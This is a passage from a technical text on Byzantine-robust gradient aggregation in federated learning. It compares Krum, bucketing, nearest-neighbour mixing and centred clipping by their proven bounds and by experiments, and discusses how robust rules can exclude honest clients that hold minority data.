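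In the ten-worker example, f is 20 per cent of the workers, so the theorem allows no grouping and Krum still returns 0. Grouping is possible in a larger system where f is a smaller share of the workers. Suppose 20 of 100 honest workers send 1, the rest send 0, and f = 5. Without grouping, Krum returns 0. With groups of four, about 40 per cent of the averages are 0 and 42 per cent are 0.25. Krum usually returns whichever of the two is more common in that round, so in about half the rounds it returns 0.25, which is only 0.05 from the honest mean.

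In the MNIST test without attackers, pairing the gradients raised Krum's accuracy on split data from 89.9 to 93.3 per cent. It helped the geometric median much more, raising its accuracy from 82.6 to 97.3 per cent. Under the mimic attack, pairing raised Krum's accuracy from 37.3 to 53.2 per cent, still far below that of averaging. Krum's guarantee did not apply to that test, because with five Byzantine workers among 25, up to 40 per cent of the pairs could contain a Byzantine worker's gradient.

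*Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, objects to the random shuffling in bucketing. The guarantee for bucketing holds on average over shuffles, but in any one round an unlucky shuffle can spread the Byzantine gradients over many groups. This uncertainty remains even if every worker computes an exact gradient.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose a method without random groups. The server replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including the gradient itself. It then runs an ordinary aggregation rule on the n averages.

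The benefit is clearest when the honest workers form two large groups. In the earlier example with 100 workers and f = 10, 49 honest workers send 1, while 41 honest workers and 10 Byzantine workers send 0. Krum returns 0, and its squared error is 1.20 times the honest variance. With mixing, each 0 becomes the average of 51 zeros and 39 ones, which is 0.43, and each 1 becomes the average of 49 ones and 41 zeros, which is 0.54. Krum then returns 0.43. The honest mean is 0.54, so the squared error falls to 0.05 times the honest variance.

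Krum's output after mixing is always the average of n − f of the original gradients. MultiKrum with m = n − f also averages n − f gradients, but it takes the ones with the lowest scores, whereas mixing takes the ones nearest to a single gradient. The two methods give the same results in the ten-worker example:

| f | Krum | MultiKrum, m = n − f | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
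| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Krum leaves out the minority's gradients even when f = 0, meaning that no attackers are assumed. MultiKrum and Bulyan include more of these gradients as f falls, and at f = 0 they return the mean of all the honest gradients.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has a robustness coefficient of at most κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

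8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For Krum, their bound of κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) makes this at most 56f/(n − 2f). That bound shrinks in proportion to f/n when f is a small share of n, as does the universal limit f/(n − 2f), so they call the method optimal, ignoring the constant factor. The table uses the tighter bound for Krum that Bareilles and colleagues proved in 2026, and the bound for MultiKrum derived earlier.

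| Upper bound on κ* | n = 1,000, f = 10 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.9 | 6.56 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 0.56 | 6.72 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 0.064 | 0.90 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.010 | 0.125 |

With 100 workers and f = 10, the theorem does not show that mixing improves Krum. MultiKrum's bound is smaller than mixing's in both columns, so a server that already averages n − f gradients has no proven reason to switch to mixing.

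Mixing takes O(n²d) time, like Krum. The server can calculate the distances between the n averages from the inner products of the original gradients, run Krum on those distances, and build only the average Krum selects.

In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST using worker momentum and 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. They divided the digits very unevenly among the honest workers. The table gives the highest accuracy (in per cent) reached in 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Training by averaging without attackers reached 98.0 per cent.

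| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean plus a small shift ("A Little Is Enough") | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Reversed honest mean ("Fall of Empires") | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Wrong labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Reversed own gradient | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Mimic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Random guessing among ten digits is right 10 per cent of the time. Mixing helped under every attack, and by a wide margin under most. This is strong evidence that mixing improves Krum, and it suggests that the theorem's constant is far too pessimistic. Mixing also did better than bucketing in another test, on CIFAR-10 with two Byzantine workers.

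However, the comparison is unfair to bucketing. The median and the trimmed mean gave identical results after bucketing, which implies that the server had nine groups, of which four could be contaminated. Krum needs at least 11 inputs to tolerate four bad ones. The experiment also left out MultiKrum, so it does not show whether mixing does better than averaging more gradients.

### An error that no rule can avoid

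When workers have different data, no method can recover the honest optimum in every case. Return to the eight workers that prefer x = 0 and the two that prefer x = 1, and suppose two of the ten are Byzantine. There are at least two possibilities:

- The two workers that prefer 1 are Byzantine. The honest optimum is then 0.
- Two of the workers that claim to prefer 0 are Byzantine. Six honest workers then prefer 0 and two prefer 1, so the honest optimum is 2/8 = 0.25.

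The server receives the same gradients in both cases, in every round, so it has to produce the same model. If it chooses 0.125, its error is 0.125 in both cases, and any other choice gives a larger error in one of them. Running more rounds or using exact gradients does not reduce this error.

For any n and f, the same argument shows that every method must sometimes stop where the squared length of the honest gradient is at least

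f/(4(n − 2f)) · G²

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a limit of the same order, f/n · G². They describe the problem of a worker whose update looks "weird". The worker may be an attacker, which the server should ignore, or a valuable source of specialised data, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases.

They also showed that the limit can be avoided if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. All the honest gradients then reach zero at the same point, so they become more similar as training proceeds, and attackers stand out. The proof of convergence to the optimum requires the average squared difference between a worker's exact gradient and the honest mean to be at most B² times the squared length of that mean, where B² is small enough. Large neural networks often can fit all their training data, but the condition on B² is much stricter. If a tenth of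 the workers are Byzantine and the rule's constant is 1, B must be below about 0.41, so the typical honest worker's gradient may differ from the mean by at most about 41 per cent of the mean's length. Workers that hold different digits are unlikely to have such similar gradients early in training.

Another option is to stop training a single model for everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the clients share most of a network, but each trains its own last layer. In the example, the two groups could then keep their different answers, 0 and 1. The paper's error bound has no permanent term for differences between clients. The approach depends on the clients having enough in common for the shared part to suit them all.

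### Setting f too low or too high

The server doesn't know how many workers are Byzantine. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), Chen, Zhang and Huang study what happens when the server's estimate is wrong. Here b is the actual number of Byzantine workers, and f is still the number the rule is set to withstand.

If f is below b, they prove that a rule can have an unlimited error and that training with it can diverge. Their example is the trimmed mean. If it drops the two largest values in a coordinate and three workers send enormous ones, one of these stays in the average. The theorem covers only some rules, since the coordinate-wise median, for instance, does not use f.

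Krum can fail in the same way. Suppose four honest workers send 0, three Byzantine workers send 10, 30 and 30, and the server has set f = 0. Each gradient's score then adds the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. An honest gradient has only three honest neighbours, so its score also includes the Byzantine gradients 10 and 30 and comes to 100 + 900 = 1,000. The gradient 10 has four neighbours at distance 10 and one at distance 20, so its score is 400 + 400 = 800. Krum returns 10, although every honest worker sent 0. It would still choose a Byzantine gradient if the attackers multiplied their values by a million.

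If f is too high, the error is limited but larger than it needs to be. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that any rule with a guarantee for f Byzantine workers has a robustness coefficient against b of them of at least

f/(n − b − f)

The ten-worker example reaches this bound. With b = 0 and f = 2, the bound is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the honest variance is 0.16, so their ratio is also 0.25.

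The proven upper bound for Krum is 6(n − b)/(n − b − f). With 100 honest workers, it rises from 6 at f = 0 to 6.7 at f = 10 and 10 at f = 40. Krum's guarantee therefore depends only weakly on f, but it is poor even when f is right. For mixing followed by Krum, the bound is 84f/(n − b − f), which has the same form as the lower limit. Because of the large constant, this bound is better than the one for Krum alone only if f is less than about 7 per cent of the number of honest workers.

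Their experiments used the trimmed mean, not Krum. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, whose data were either similar to one another or very different. The Byzantine clients sent random numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| f | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
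|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, setting f one too low was far worse than setting it three too high. When nobody attacked, protection lost few points if the workers' data was similar, but up to 22 points if the data was very different.

These figures give a rough idea of when protection is worth having. Suppose either four clients attack or none do, and the server must choose between f = 0 and f = 4. Then f = 4 gives the higher expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is above about 3 per cent when the clients have similar data, or above about 28 per cent when their data are very different. These thresholds would change if the attackers were cleverer or if the server used Krum.

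### How much exclusion is necessary

In the ten-worker example with f = 2, a worst-case guarantee requires leaving out the unusual workers. The two workers that sent 1 could be Byzantine, so any rule with a finite κ* has to return 0, as in the earlier argument for the universal limit. If no worker is hostile, the mistake is choosing f = 2, and replacing Krum with another robust rule would not help.

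The answer does not justify everything Krum discards. At f = 1 or f = 0, Krum still returns 0, while MultiKrum with m = n − f and mixing move towards the honest mean. The same is true when the workers form two large groups, where Krum's error was about 24 times as large without mixing as with it. Krum excludes these workers because it returns a single gradient, although the guarantee does not require it to.

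It is also possible to choose a different guarantee. A finite κ* requires the error to be zero whenever the honest workers agree exactly, however far away the others are. Centred clipping, a rule that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend, does not guarantee this. The server starts from a guess of the mean, shortens each gradient's difference from that guess to at most a radius τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to the guess. With a guess of 0 and τ = 0.5, the ten workers' gradients give 0.1, so the minority keeps some influence. Two attackers sending 1 would have the same influence, but sending a larger number would not increase it. In the MNIST test on data split by digit, centred clipping reached 98.78 per cent without attackers, the same as averaging. However, the server has to choose τ, which means deciding in advance how far honest workers may differ.

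### Whose data the rules exclude

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that aggregation favours dominant clients and that systems undervalue or exclude clients with rare or minority data. The model then serves those clients poorly, which marginalises them further. The paper discusses federated learning in general and does not measure how often a particular rule rejects clients.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured the effect on real heart-disease data from four hospitals, breast-cancer data from six regions and skin-lesion images from six centres. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 6 per cent of the training patients. In the other two data sets, these rules tended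 to discount larger participants. One centre held 53 per cent of the skin images, so a rule that ignores how much data each worker holds can discount most of the data by discounting one worker.

Distance-based rules are poorly suited to groups this small. Krum needs five workers to withstand one attacker and seven to withstand two, so it cannot protect four hospitals and can protect six against only one attacker. Bulyan needs seven workers to withstand one attacker, so it can protect neither group. Bucketing does not help, because averaging six hospitals' gradients in pairs leaves three averages, too few for Krum.

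Malkani also measured the effect of losing a large participant by comparing the result when the largest hospital attacked with a run in which that hospital was absent. On the heart data, rules that ignore data size lost 15 to 19 percentage points because the hospital's honest data were missing, and at most about 3 more because of the attack itself. On the skin images, the missing data accounted for a loss of 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack for 2.3 to 3.8. Wrongly rejecting an honest hospital of that size could therefore do more damage than these attacks did.

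When the hospitals were weighted by their amount of data, the largest skin centre had more than half the weight, so it alone determined the weighted median and the weighted geometric median. When that centre attacked, the rules that depend on these weights lost 16 to 25 points to the attack itself.

The server can filter gradients better if it has other information. *FUSE* (2026) considers training that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients for whom the model performs poorly, so that it improves for them. Such an update resembles an attacker's scaled-up gradient, so *FUSE* gives the server a small set of trusted, labelled examples to help it tell the two apart. In tests on four data sets with seven attacks, the server rejected between 0 and 9.7 per cent of honest updates from clients with high losses. However, the server needs a source of trusted examples, and if they do not include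 the kind of data a minority of clients holds, they may be little help in recognising that minority's honest updates.
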